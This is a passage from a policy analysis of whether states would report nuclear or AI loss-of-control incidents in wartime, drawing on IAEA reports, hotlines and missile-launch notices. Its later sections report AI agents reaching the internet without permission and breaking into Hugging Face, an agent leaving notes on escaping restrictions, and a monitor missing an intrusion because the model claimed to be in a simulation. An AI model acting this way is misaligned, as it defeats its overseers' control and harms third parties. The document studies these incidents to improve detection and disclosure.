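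Novotná and Handrlica also apply their reading to a 1998 agreement between Slovakia and Ukraine, under which Ukraine must tell Slovakia about nuclear accidents on its territory. They suggest that Russia's duty under the 1986 convention replaces Ukraine's duty under this agreement while Russia holds the plant. This would leave Slovakia worse off, because Russia is not a party to the agreement and Slovakia could not hold it to any obligation in the agreement that goes beyond the convention.

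A Russian notice would probably describe Zaporizhzhia as a Russian plant, and Ukraine would object. The IAEA would still have to pass on the warning. A standard sentence stating that a notice does not affect a territory's legal status would remove one excuse for not sending it.

### Keeping information from an enemy

The convention has no exception for national security, so a state cannot withhold the required notice, but it has some discretion over the details. It must give the exact location only "where appropriate", so a navy could perhaps report a leaking submarine reactor without revealing the submarine's position.

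A state at war might try to suspend the duty instead. Article 14 of the draft articles allows a state that is defending itself to suspend a treaty, but only to the extent that the treaty is incompatible with its self-defence. A duty to report a leak from a power station would rarely be incompatible. The state would have a stronger case for suspending the duty to report a damaged submarine, because the enemy could use the report to hunt for it.

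Article 15 bars an aggressor from suspending a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. But in most wars, both sides say they are defending themselves. The Commission expected the UN Security Council to decide which state was the aggressor, and accepted that the question would "remain in limbo" until then. If the aggressor is one of the Council's five permanent members, it can veto the decision.

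Under Article 9, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties or the treaty's depositary, the official who keeps its records, and the other parties may object. Caflisch points out that without such a notice the treaty continues to apply. A government that keeps quiet after an accident has therefore broken the duty rather than suspended it. Announcing a suspension on the day of the accident would undermine the secrecy, because other states would immediately ask what had happened. The text of the Early Notification Convention published by the Centre for International Law names the head of the IAEA as depositary, so the announcement would reach the agency that is supposed to receive accident reports.

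A belligerent could also argue that it owed the duty to neutral states but not to its enemy. This argument has some precedent. In January 1948 the legal adviser to the US State Department wrote that the Second World War had ended or suspended the operation of non-political multilateral treaties only between opposing belligerents, and that these treaties had remained in force between belligerents and neutrals. The British Foreign Office took a similar view the same month, reasoning that enemies could not carry out such treaties once normal peaceful relations had stopped.

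The British reason does not apply to the Early Notification Convention, because a state can send its notice through the IAEA without contacting the enemy. The International Law Commission quotes both letters but concludes that courts no longer treat suspension for the length of a war as the normal result.

A state at war would also find it difficult in practice to warn neutrals without warning its enemy. If it has to warn a neutral neighbour, it must also notify the IAEA, which would pass the news on to the enemy. The legal argument would matter most if the fallout threatened only the enemy, because the state would then owe no neutral a warning. This could happen if the wind was blowing straight across the front line.

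### What an AI agreement would have to spell out

An AI agreement between two rivals would be less likely to survive a war than the Early Notification Convention, because it would have no neutral parties. It might also look too political to survive. In 1929 the US Supreme Court included treaties of friendship and alliance among those that war annuls, and a channel set up at a summit to improve relations could seem similar. The drafters would therefore need to address war explicitly in the text.

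A treaty could settle this with one sentence stating that the duty applies in peace and in armed conflict, towards enemies as well as neutrals, whatever caused the loss of control. Under Article 4 of the draft articles, such a provision would decide the matter. It must mention the cause because the enemy may have hacked the system, and its owner could otherwise say that this was an attack and not an incident.

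Military systems need a separate provision. If the text did not mention them, each side would probably assume that its own were exempt. Armed forces might accept a duty that covered their systems but limited what they had to reveal. A state could report where copies were running and how to stop them without describing how the system was built. Where the most useful details are also military secrets, like the hacking agent's stolen passwords, the drafters would have to decide whether disclosure or secrecy took priority. They would have a better chance of agreeing on this in peacetime.

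The phrase "jurisdiction or control" would work badly for AI. An escaped system is outside its operators' control, so a government could argue that its duty ended when the system escaped. A safer rule would place the duty on the state that operated the system, or whose companies did, and on any state that controls a data centre where copies are running. In the hacking case, the ministry's government and the two neutral countries hosting the copies would have to report what they knew.

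War could also produce AI cases like Zaporizhzhia. An army might capture a data centre while the owner's model was still running there, or use a model it had stolen. In either case, both states should have to report, and the text should make clear that reporting is not an admission of ownership or blame.

The agreement would also need a third party to deliver messages, because enemies may have cut their direct lines or may refuse to answer them. States at war have long dealt with each other through neutral states, for example to arrange exchanges of personnel. An AI agreement could name a neutral government or an international body in advance and require it to staff an office day and night and forward every report at once to all the states that might be affected. If the drafters left this choice until war began, the two sides would have to agree on a messenger while copies of the AI were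 spreading.

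## What hostile states have told each other during wars and crises

A government at war may still have a legal duty to report a nuclear accident, but it might not do so. Since 2022, Ukraine, Russia and Iran have all reported to the IAEA on nuclear sites that came under fire. These reports are the closest available evidence of what a state at war will tell outsiders about a danger on its own territory.

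A state at war can report damage and blame the enemy, assure others that no radiation has escaped, or admit a failure of its own. Blame and reassurance usually help the state that sends them, while an admission usually harms it. A state reporting that it had lost control of an AI would have to admit a failure, unless it could blame the enemy for the loss.

### Ukraine's reports in 2022

Ukraine began reporting to the IAEA within hours of the Russian invasion. At 06:41 on 24 February 2022, the agency's emergency manager learned that Ukraine's nuclear regulator had reported Russian troops at Chernobyl, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2022). The regulator was acting as Ukraine's official contact under the Early Notification Convention, and the agency shared the news through its secure emergency website. This was closer to a formal use of the convention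 than any of the five peacetime cases, although Ukraine was reporting soldiers rather than a radioactive release.

The next day, radiation readings at Chernobyl rose. Ukraine's regulator suggested that heavy military vehicles had stirred up soil contaminated in 1986. In *Update 1* (2022), the IAEA reported readings of up to 9.46 microsieverts an hour and judged them low. At the highest rate, a person would have taken more than four days to reach the usual yearly limit for the public. Russia's defence ministry said that its paratroopers held the site and that radiation was normal, which differed from Ukraine's account more in tone than in substance.

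Ukraine reported the attack on the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in two stages, much as the convention prescribes. Its first message, which the IAEA published at 06:06 Vienna time on 4 March in *Update 10* (2022), said that shells had hit the site overnight and that radiation levels had not changed. Five hours later, *Update 11* (2022) added that Russian forces had taken the plant, that a projectile had set fire to a training building, that two people were hurt and that no radioactive material had escaped. Ukraine also acknowledged that staff could not yet reach the whole site to check the safety systems.

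Ukraine was open about its losses. When shells hit a research facility in Kharkiv on 6 March, the regulator listed the damage down to the broken windows. In April it sent the IAEA a long list of equipment it needed, including radiation monitors, vehicles and generators. The list showed Russia how badly Ukraine's monitoring had suffered, but it also documented the harm Russia had done.

Ukraine could report only what it knew, and it knew less once Russian forces occupied its nuclear sites. On 6 March it told the IAEA that the managers at Zaporizhzhia needed a Russian commander's approval for everything they did. Russian forces had also switched off some mobile networks and the internet at the site, according to the IAEA's *Update 13* (2022). Landlines, email and fax had stopped working. Automatic radiation readings from Chernobyl had stopped reaching the agency on the first day of the war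 and resumed only on 6 June, according to the IAEA's *Update 80* (2022). About three weeks into the occupation, the Ukrainian regulator lost all contact with the Chernobyl site and had to rely on off-site managers.

During those weeks, people claimed that Russian soldiers had received high doses of radiation while digging in the contaminated zone. The IAEA could not confirm this. After the Russians withdrew, its experts measured radiation at the excavations and found levels three to five times those on the nearby road, but still low. These measurements make serious radiation illness unlikely, but if soldiers did fall ill, Russia had a failure of its own to report.

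### What Russia reported

Russia also wrote to the IAEA. In a letter of 1 March 2022, its mission in Vienna said that Russian forces had taken control of the territory around the Zaporizhzhia plant and that radiation was normal, according to the IAEA's *Update 6* (2022). Earlier that day, Ukraine had told the agency that its national operator still controlled all the country's nuclear plants. Both statements were probably true, because Russian troops did not take the plant itself until three days later.

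The accounts conflicted more seriously that August, when shells hit the plant repeatedly. Ukraine reported that an attack near the used-fuel store had injured a guard and damaged walls and a roof, but that the available readings were normal (IAEA, *Update 89*, 2022). Both governments acknowledged several hits, including ten artillery strikes on 11 August, and each blamed the other, according to the American Nuclear Society. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that the two had also given his agency contradictory information about the plant's condition and the damage to it. The agency could not tell which version was right because it had no staff on the site (IAEA, *Hostilities at Zaporizhzya NPP Must Stop*, 2022).

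IAEA staff have been at the Zaporizhzhia plant since September 2022. They can observe some things directly, and the plant's Russian-appointed managers can report to them without contacting Kyiv. In 2024 the managers told them that shelling and fire had destroyed a radiation monitoring station 16 kilometres away (IAEA, *Update 235*, 2024). The managers also confirmed that a mine had exploded beside the cooling pond on 11 June that year, but did not give the cause (World Nuclear News, *IAEA reports mine explosion close to Zaporizhzhia cooling pond*). By June 2025 Russia's nuclear regulator was discussing the plant's water and power problems with the IAEA team (IAEA, *Update 297*, 2025).

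Russia reported fastest when Ukrainian forces approached a nuclear plant in Russia. On 9 August 2024 its mission told the IAEA that staff at the Kursk plant had found fragments the day before, presumably from intercepted rockets, including some in the area where the plant processes radioactive waste. According to TASS, it accused Ukraine of threatening the world's nuclear industry. Two weeks later, according to the IAEA (2024), Russia brought down a drone and reported the same day that its remains were about 100 metres from the plant's used fuel store.

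None of these fragments is known to have harmed anyone. Five years earlier, after the explosion at Nyonoksa killed several people, Russia told the IAEA nothing until the agency asked. The government and its contact points in Vienna were the same in both cases, but the report from Kursk made Ukraine look reckless, while a report from Nyonoksa would have exposed a failed weapon.

IAEA staff were at Chernobyl when a drone hit the shelter over the destroyed reactor at 01:50 on 14 February 2025. They heard the explosion and saw the fire from their dormitory, according to the IAEA's *Update 275* (2025). Ukraine reported the strike that day, and Russia denied responsibility.

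### The power cuts at Zaporizhzhia

All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia are shut down, but electric pumps must still cool their fuel. The main power line has been out of service since 24 March 2026, which left the plant with one other line. The plant lost that line too at about 21:00 on 10 June, after an attack on a substation across the Dnipro river. It was the 19th time in the war that the plant had lost all outside power, according to the IAEA's announcement, reproduced by CGTN (2026). The 18th outage, only days earlier, lasted 15 hours, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *External power supply restored at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant after 15-hour blackout* (2026).

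The June attack came while crews were preparing to repair the main line under a local ceasefire that the IAEA had arranged. Ukraine holds the far bank of the river, so a Russian strike is the likelier cause, but the agency named no attacker. In early July it announced the 21st power loss and attributed it to "military activity", again without naming an attacker.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant's 28th loss of off-site power began at 05:28 on 25 November, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026). Sixteen of the 28 losses have happened this year. Reuters' *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) reports that the IAEA is trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire, and that Russia and Ukraine still routinely accuse each other of endangering the plant.

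The IAEA's refusal to assign blame annoys people who want to know who is shelling a nuclear plant, but it probably explains why both armies keep agreeing to the ceasefires it arranges. The 1986 convention has the agency receive reports and pass them on. It now also checks reports on the spot, tells each side what the other will accept and gets repair crews to the front line.

It also publishes facts that armies normally hide. In November it announced that the plant had turned off its heating and two of its four running generators to save fuel, that the cooling water was getting warmer, and that it had diesel for more than ten days. A diesel shortage at Zaporizhzhia endangers people on both sides of the river, and announcing it puts pressure on both governments to allow repairs, although an enemy could also use the information.

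### Iran: prompt about radiation, silent about uranium

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States struck those at Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan. The same day, Iran's nuclear regulator told the IAEA that radiation outside the sites had not increased, according to the agency's *Update on Developments in Iran (4)* (2025). The IAEA warned that there could be radioactive and chemical contamination inside the buildings.

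Iran's assurance was probably true. Damaged enrichment plants release uranium compounds, whose main danger is poisoning people nearby, and the agency had expected no effects outside the sites. Five days later, according to the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (7)* (2025), Grossi said that a network of monitors in 48 countries would have detected a large release from any damaged reactor. The agency could therefore check for the worst possibility, but the network was not designed to find a small uranium leak at Natanz, so the agency depended on Iran's word for that.

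Iran told the IAEA much less about its uranium. Inspectors had last verified its stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a few days before the bombing. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that seventeen months after the bombing, Iran had still not said what had happened to the stock or let inspectors return to the bombed sites. On 12 June 2025, Iran had told the agency about another enrichment plant at Isfahan (also spelled Esfahan). Inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

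The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Iran is withholding information that its safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires, but the Early Notification Convention does not oblige it to say where undamaged uranium is stored. Iran also has an obvious military reason to withhold this information. If it revealed that the uranium had survived and where it was, its enemies would know what to bomb next. They attacked again on 28 February 2026.

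During the 2026 war Iran reported several strikes near its only nuclear power plant, at Bushehr on the Gulf coast. After a report from Iran, the IAEA confirmed that a projectile had destroyed a structure 350 metres from the reactor on 17 March (World Nuclear News, *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor*). Rosatom, which had about 480 people there, published its own account, including the time of the strike. On 4 April Iran reported that a fourth strike had killed a guard and damaged a building, but that radiation had not increased (UN News, *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack*, 2026). Two days later the IAEA said that satellite pictures confirmed recent impacts, one of them 75 metres from the edge of the site (Reuters, 2026).

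In the last quarter, inspectors visited only one Iranian site, the undamaged Bushehr plant. Iran has thus been fairly open with the agency about a power station during the war, but secretive with it about material that could go into a bomb. Whether a state reports in wartime can therefore depend on what it would be reporting.

The attacking governments said most about their targets and their success. President Trump announced the American strikes of June 2025 within hours and said they had obliterated the enrichment sites. But the IAEA could not determine how badly the halls inside Fordow were damaged, according to its *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025). In late March 2026 Israel's military named two other nuclear sites it had struck but did not mention Bushehr, where Iran had just reported a third strike, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran reports strike at Bushehr nuclear plant,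 third in 10 days*. If an Israeli or American weapon had landed beside a working reactor by mistake, the government that fired it would have had a failure to admit, but the IAEA learned of the strikes at Bushehr from Iran.

### How many of these messages were admissions?

No government clearly admitted a failure of its own in these messages. Ukraine came closest in a message sent on 6 March 2022. Its regulator said it had lost contact with every business and institution in the port of Mariupol that used strong radioactive sources, and did not know what condition the sources were in. The IAEA later offered to help find sources that were no longer under regulatory control.

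In the second week of the war, Ukraine had in effect told an agency that it had lost control of dangerous material, and the agency would tell everyone, including Russia. But Russian forces were attacking the city, so the message embarrassed Russia more than Ukraine. It also revealed nothing of military value.

Russia's reports about Zaporizhzhia include two weaker candidates. The plant confirmed that a mine had exploded next to its cooling pond, in an area under Russian control, but left out the cause, which might have been embarrassing. Russia's regulator and the plant accepted that the reactors could not restart until the water and power problems were solved, but Russia blames those problems on Ukraine.

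The total of zero could mean that belligerents hide their own accidents, or that they had none to admit. Nobody outside these governments knows of a serious radiation accident in either war that a state brought on itself. The IAEA has published more than 300 updates on Ukraine alone, which shows that belligerents can keep a reporting system running for years under fire, but not that one would use it to report its own mistake.

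War also makes it easier to avoid admitting fault. If a pump failed at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant because of poor maintenance, the plant's managers could blame shelling, and often the shelling would have contributed. A ministry could blame enemy hackers for an escaped AI agent in the same way.

### Admissions between rivals

Governments have admitted failures to their rivals outside open war. On 3 October 1986, a week after states had adopted the two nuclear conventions, an explosion and fire crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. The next day Gorbachev sent President Reagan a private message about the accident, assuring him there was no danger of a nuclear explosion or contamination. TASS also announced the accident publicly. The submarine sank on 6 October.

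Five months earlier, the same leadership had told nobody downwind of Chernobyl about the accident. It may have learned from that experience, but it also had little chance of hiding a burning submarine in waters the US Navy watched closely, and Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland the following week.

A case from 2022 is even closer to an AI incident, because India fired a missile by accident. On 9 March the cruise missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Both countries have nuclear weapons, they have fought several wars, and a hotline links their military headquarters, but India did not warn Pakistan during the flight or promptly afterwards. Pakistan's armed forces, which had tracked the missile on radar, announced the intrusion on 10 March, and India admitted the accident the next day.

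India at first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during maintenance. In August it dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures. It may not have known the cause in March, since two days is a short time for an inquiry. But even without knowing the cause, India could have told Pakistan at once that the launch was a mistake and that the missile carried no warhead, which is what Pakistan needed to know during the few minutes of flight.

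In January 2020 Iran took three days to admit that it had shot down a Ukrainian airliner. Its air defences hit the plane shortly after it left Tehran, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, and all 176 people on board died. Iranian officials first blamed a mechanical fault. On 9 January Canada's prime minister said that intelligence from several sources pointed to an Iranian missile, and on 11 January Iran's armed forces admitted shooting down the plane and called it human error.

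In all three cases, outsiders already had the evidence or were about to get it. This fits the view that governments mostly admit what they cannot hide. But the cases also suggest that being caught does not produce an early warning, since India and Iran admitted the truth when it was too late to help anyone in danger.

### The agreements of 1971 and 1988

In their agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, which Andrei Gromyko signed in Washington on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The weapon's owner must make every effort to disarm or destroy it before it does damage. Each side must also warn the other if its radars detect unidentified objects or if something interferes with its warning systems,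 where this could create the same risk.

This agreement is relevant to anyone drafting a similar duty for AI because it covers weapons. In 1986 the United States fought to keep nuclear weapons out of the Early Notification Convention, although it had already accepted a duty to notify its main enemy, the Soviet Union, of accidents involving them in 1971. The 1971 agreement sets a much higher threshold for notification, which a crash like the one at Palomares would seldom meet. The message also goes privately to one government, and the sender has a strong interest in preventing a mistaken retaliation. Armed forces that would never agree to a general duty to report AI incidents might agree to one this narrow.

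The agreement has lasted more than half a century, but there seems to be no public record of either government using it to report a lost or unauthorised weapon. Perhaps neither has had an incident that serious.

Missile-launch notices have been used far more. Under an agreement of 31 May 1988, each side tells the other at least 24 hours before it launches a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and where the missile should come down. Two centres in Washington and Moscow, which work around the clock, exchange the notices in writing.

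The notices continued after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia notified the United States before testing its Sarmat missile in April 2022, and the Pentagon said Russia had done so properly. When President Putin suspended New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, on 21 February 2023, the Russian foreign ministry promised to keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. On 29 March, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov seemed to say that all notices had stopped, but he soon explained that missile launch notices would continue.

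In November 2024 Russia even used the same channel to give notice of an attack, alerting the United States about half an hour before it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice but does not cover missiles of that range. Russia evidently wanted to make sure that the Americans did not mistake the launch for a nuclear strike, and it did not send the warning to the people it was about to hit.

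A state gives up very little by sending a launch notice. American satellites detect a large missile within moments of its launch, so the notice reveals only the timing. It describes something the sender has planned and contains no admission. The two governments also weren't openly at war with each other, although the United States was arming Ukraine. Still, the notices show that a narrow, written, routine exchange can survive a collapse in relations that ended much of the rest of arms control.

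A notice must reach the people who would otherwise raise the alarm. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that it had told Russia and other countries about weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase opened. The alarm ended within minutes.

### Calls that nobody answered

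China and the United States had a hotline between their presidents by 1998, but it failed in the first serious crisis. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States quickly said the bombing was a mistake. President Clinton apologised in public, but President Jiang Zemin did not take his call until 14 May.

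This is the closest case to a state at war promptly admitting a deadly failure to a government that had reason to suspect an attack. In June an American envoy went to Beijing to explain that planners had used outdated maps and picked the wrong building, but the Chinese government rejected the explanation. Many people in China still think the bombing was deliberate. The United States had strong reason to call it an accident whether or not it was one, and a ministry with an escaped AI agent would have the same reason.

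On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American aircraft landed on the island, where China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. For hours after the collision, the American ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials to return his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister also declined a call from his American counterpart.

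Chinese leaders may have stayed silent because they wanted to agree on a position before anyone spoke for them, or because they wanted to show anger. Either motive could recur. A senior official can refuse to answer a phone call, while a written notice can go through even if nobody wants to talk. That is a good reason to build the AI incident channel that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 around written messages, more like the 1988 notices than the presidents' telephone.

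### How much of this applies to AI

In several of these cases, as with an escaped AI, one government knew something that another needed to know within minutes or hours, and each had reason to suspect the other's motives. The most useful messages were short and technical. It would have helped Pakistan to be told that the missile had no warhead, much as it would help the hospitals in the hacking case to receive a list of the stolen passwords.

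The main difference is that the nuclear sites at Zaporizhzhia and Bushehr were already publicly known. Inspectors had visited them for years, and satellites and foreign monitors could check part of what Ukraine, Russia and Iran reported. A military AI agent may be secret until its owner reports it. In that respect it is more like Iran's missing uranium than the Bushehr reactor, and Iran has kept quiet about the uranium for a year and a half.

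A radiation release from the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant would endanger both Russians and Ukrainians, which helps explain why both armies have accepted eight local ceasefires around it. If an escaped AI attacked only the enemy's hospitals, its owner would not have this reason to stop it. An AI that damaged both sides' power grids would be more like the Zaporizhzhia case, and the record there gives some reason to expect the two sides to cooperate through a go-between, though each might blame the other for the escape.

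The missile agreements depend on a shared fear of nuclear war. The same fear might lead a state at war to report an escaped AI that had got into nuclear command networks or early-warning radars, because the enemy could mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike. The 1971 agreement requires Russia and the United States to warn each other of signs of interference with their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war, whatever the cause, so it might already cover some of these incidents. Neither government has made a comparable promise about an AI loose in hospital computers.

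## Whether outsiders could detect a concealed loss of control

If governments mostly admit what they cannot hide, whether a government would report an escaped AI depends partly on how well it could hide the escape. Few accidents leave evidence as hard to conceal as reactor fallout.

### What an escaped AI shares with fallout

Anyone downwind of a nuclear accident can measure its fallout without the responsible government's permission, and the isotopes and weather records indicate where it came from. Within six hours of the Forsmark alarm, Swedish scientists had narrowed the possible sources to five, all in the Soviet Union.

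An escaped AI can also cross borders, but it leaves traces only on the computers and networks it uses. The owners of those systems hold any records, and outsiders usually cannot see them. Attempted break-ins are so common that one more does not stand out the way ruthenium-106 does in clean air.

An AI's tools, the passwords it has stolen and its coding habits could help investigators identify it, much as isotopes help identify the source of a radioactive release. The route its messages take across the internet could help them trace it, as wind patterns do for fallout. These clues are easier to disguise than a fixed physical property such as the half-life of caesium, because an AI can switch tools or work through a stranger's account, which would lead investigators to the stranger first.

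### Where outsiders could look

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) examined whether outsiders could detect a loss of control through open-source intelligence, evidence that anyone can lawfully collect. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation, then listed twelve possible traces and rated how feasible each was to observe and how much it would reveal.

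They concluded that detection was partly feasible and worth building now. But they found that open sources alone cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies keep many of the best traces, such as internal logs, private.

Conversations that users publish score high on both ratings, and one monitoring project has already used them to document hundreds of incidents. A secret military AI agent has no public users, so this method would miss it.

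Unusual use of computing power is another possible sign. An advanced agent needs a large model for every step of its reasoning, and a few cloud companies run most such models. Bollinger and colleagues call traffic to these companies the most reliable place to look. But the companies can see that traffic much better than the public can, and an agent running on a ministry's own machines would not appear in it.

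A copy of the model on someone else's server would be stronger evidence, because the server's owner could preserve it and compare it with known models. The study rates unexpected copying as hard for outsiders to observe unless regulators give them access, which is difficult to reconcile with its claim that existing open-source methods are enough to monitor it. An AI can also do harm abroad without leaving a copy there. In the intrusions described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), no model copied itself elsewhere.

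Staff can leak information about a loss of control that outsiders have no way to measure. After OpenAI admitted in July 2026 that its models had attacked Hugging Face, an employee spoke anonymously to a reporter within three days. A soldier who spoke to a reporter in wartime would risk prison, and fewer people would know the secret.

Enemy intelligence services may have the best chance of finding out about a secret system. They could intercept orders to disconnect networks, or recruit someone on the team. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes that analysts track seven warning signs, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and rate the danger from 0 to 5. This could help an agency interpret scattered reports, but the agency would still have to obtain them. An agency that learns of an escape may also keep quiet to protect its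 source, so the government responsible may not know that another country has found out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

When the open-source study appeared on 23 June 2026, nobody had tested its methods on a real loss of control, because nobody had confirmed one. Less than three weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, looking for answers to the test.

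OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day it noticed, so it is debatable whether it had lost control, if that means being unable to regain it easily. But the agents had acted outside its control for more than a week, and OpenAI had not understood what they were doing. The incident is therefore a good test of whether outsiders would notice.

These dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), with details from OpenAI's accompanying technical report.

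| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; staff trace the activity to a test and decide not to stop it |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI investigates a second alert, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's internal systems |
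| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion that week, announces it and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents |
| 20 July | The two companies' evidence matches, and OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
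| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI had the earliest warning signs. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders had already traced the activity of 27 June to agents moving through the company's network. OpenAI now accepts that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner. But Hugging Face was the first to recognise an attack on its own systems, and stopped it without OpenAI's help.

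In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the August report, the alert of 19 July concerned attacks on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and at first nobody connected the two.

The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI's agents almost by chance. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's computers in its own evidence, so it might eventually have identified OpenAI without help, but it had not publicly named a suspect in the week since the attack ended.

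The police learned of the attack before anyone knew its source. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police. Calcalist's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before hearing from OpenAI. Both may be true, since Hugging Face mentioned more than one agency. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reviewed the evidence on 29 July and could not establish when, or whether, Hugging Face had told the FBI.

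Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to investigate, and few hospitals could do what it did. It used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the agents' actions in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines.

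### Incidents that nobody outside had noticed

The break-in prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and within two days it had found the three intrusions into other organisations' systems. It told those affected on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

That first search missed a fourth intrusion, from January 2026. Anthropic did not find it until August, even though the company held the records. It then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

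Some of the monitoring software that Anthropic has since tested would still have missed the intrusion that most worries the company. The software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which was enough for the software to treat the intrusion as simulated.

Outsiders detected part of the incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the maintainer of a software project spotted an agent's malicious code and refused to accept it, despite pressure from the agent's fake identities.

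Other incidents may have stayed inside the companies. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while". Calcalist reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's systems explaining how agents could escape the company's restrictions. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the July break-in.

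CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, who explains that such incidents can stay hidden because companies are under more pressure to disclose harm to others than problems confined to their own systems. Outsiders cannot say how many there have been, just as they cannot count the nuclear accidents that governments successfully hid.

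Anthropic's disclosures suggest that fear of discovery is not the only reason to report. The company told organisations about break-ins that they had missed and might never have found. But it did so in peacetime, days after a competitor's admission had led people to ask whether other developers had the same problem. A defence ministry at war would face much less of that pressure.

### What war changes

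Even in peacetime, Hugging Face mistook an accident for a deliberate attack. In its statement of 16 July, it recognised that an AI had carried out the intrusion but assumed that a person had ordered it, and it considered whether "the attacker" had used an unrestricted model or tricked a commercial one.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Between two countries at war, the victim would have even less reason to consider an accident, because each side expects cyberattacks from the other. If its hospital computers failed, it would suspect the enemy.

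The victim might therefore identify the right country quickly and still misunderstand what had happened. For example, technicians could trace the failures in their hospitals to a hacking agent owned by the enemy's defence ministry without learning that the ministry had lost control of the agent, which is the fact the ministry is trying to conceal.

The agent's behaviour might reveal that it was out of control. At Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed connected with the test. An employee who studied the attack told Forlini that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they ran it only as a simulation. An ordinary criminal would probably have behaved differently. The experts interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought that one of the most useful signs of an AI being out of control was great skill spent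 on a trivial goal.

An agent designed to attack the enemy's networks would not show this mismatch, because attacks on hospitals would look like a military operation, even though they would be criminal. Better evidence of a loss of control would be an agent that kept attacking during a ceasefire both sides otherwise respected, or one that attacked its owner's allies. The agent might also attack its owner, as OpenAI's agents did, but the enemy might not hear about it.

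The ministry could truthfully deny having ordered the attacks, but few people would believe a denial alone. Comparing evidence could help a little. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the connection by discovering that they held some of the same stolen passwords, and two enemies could make a similar comparison through a neutral government. A match would show whose agent carried out the attacks, but not whether anyone had ordered them.

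OpenAI let outsiders investigate why its agents had behaved as they did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on its premises for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). During a war, a ministry would be very reluctant to give that kind of access to experts from an enemy country, or even a neutral one.

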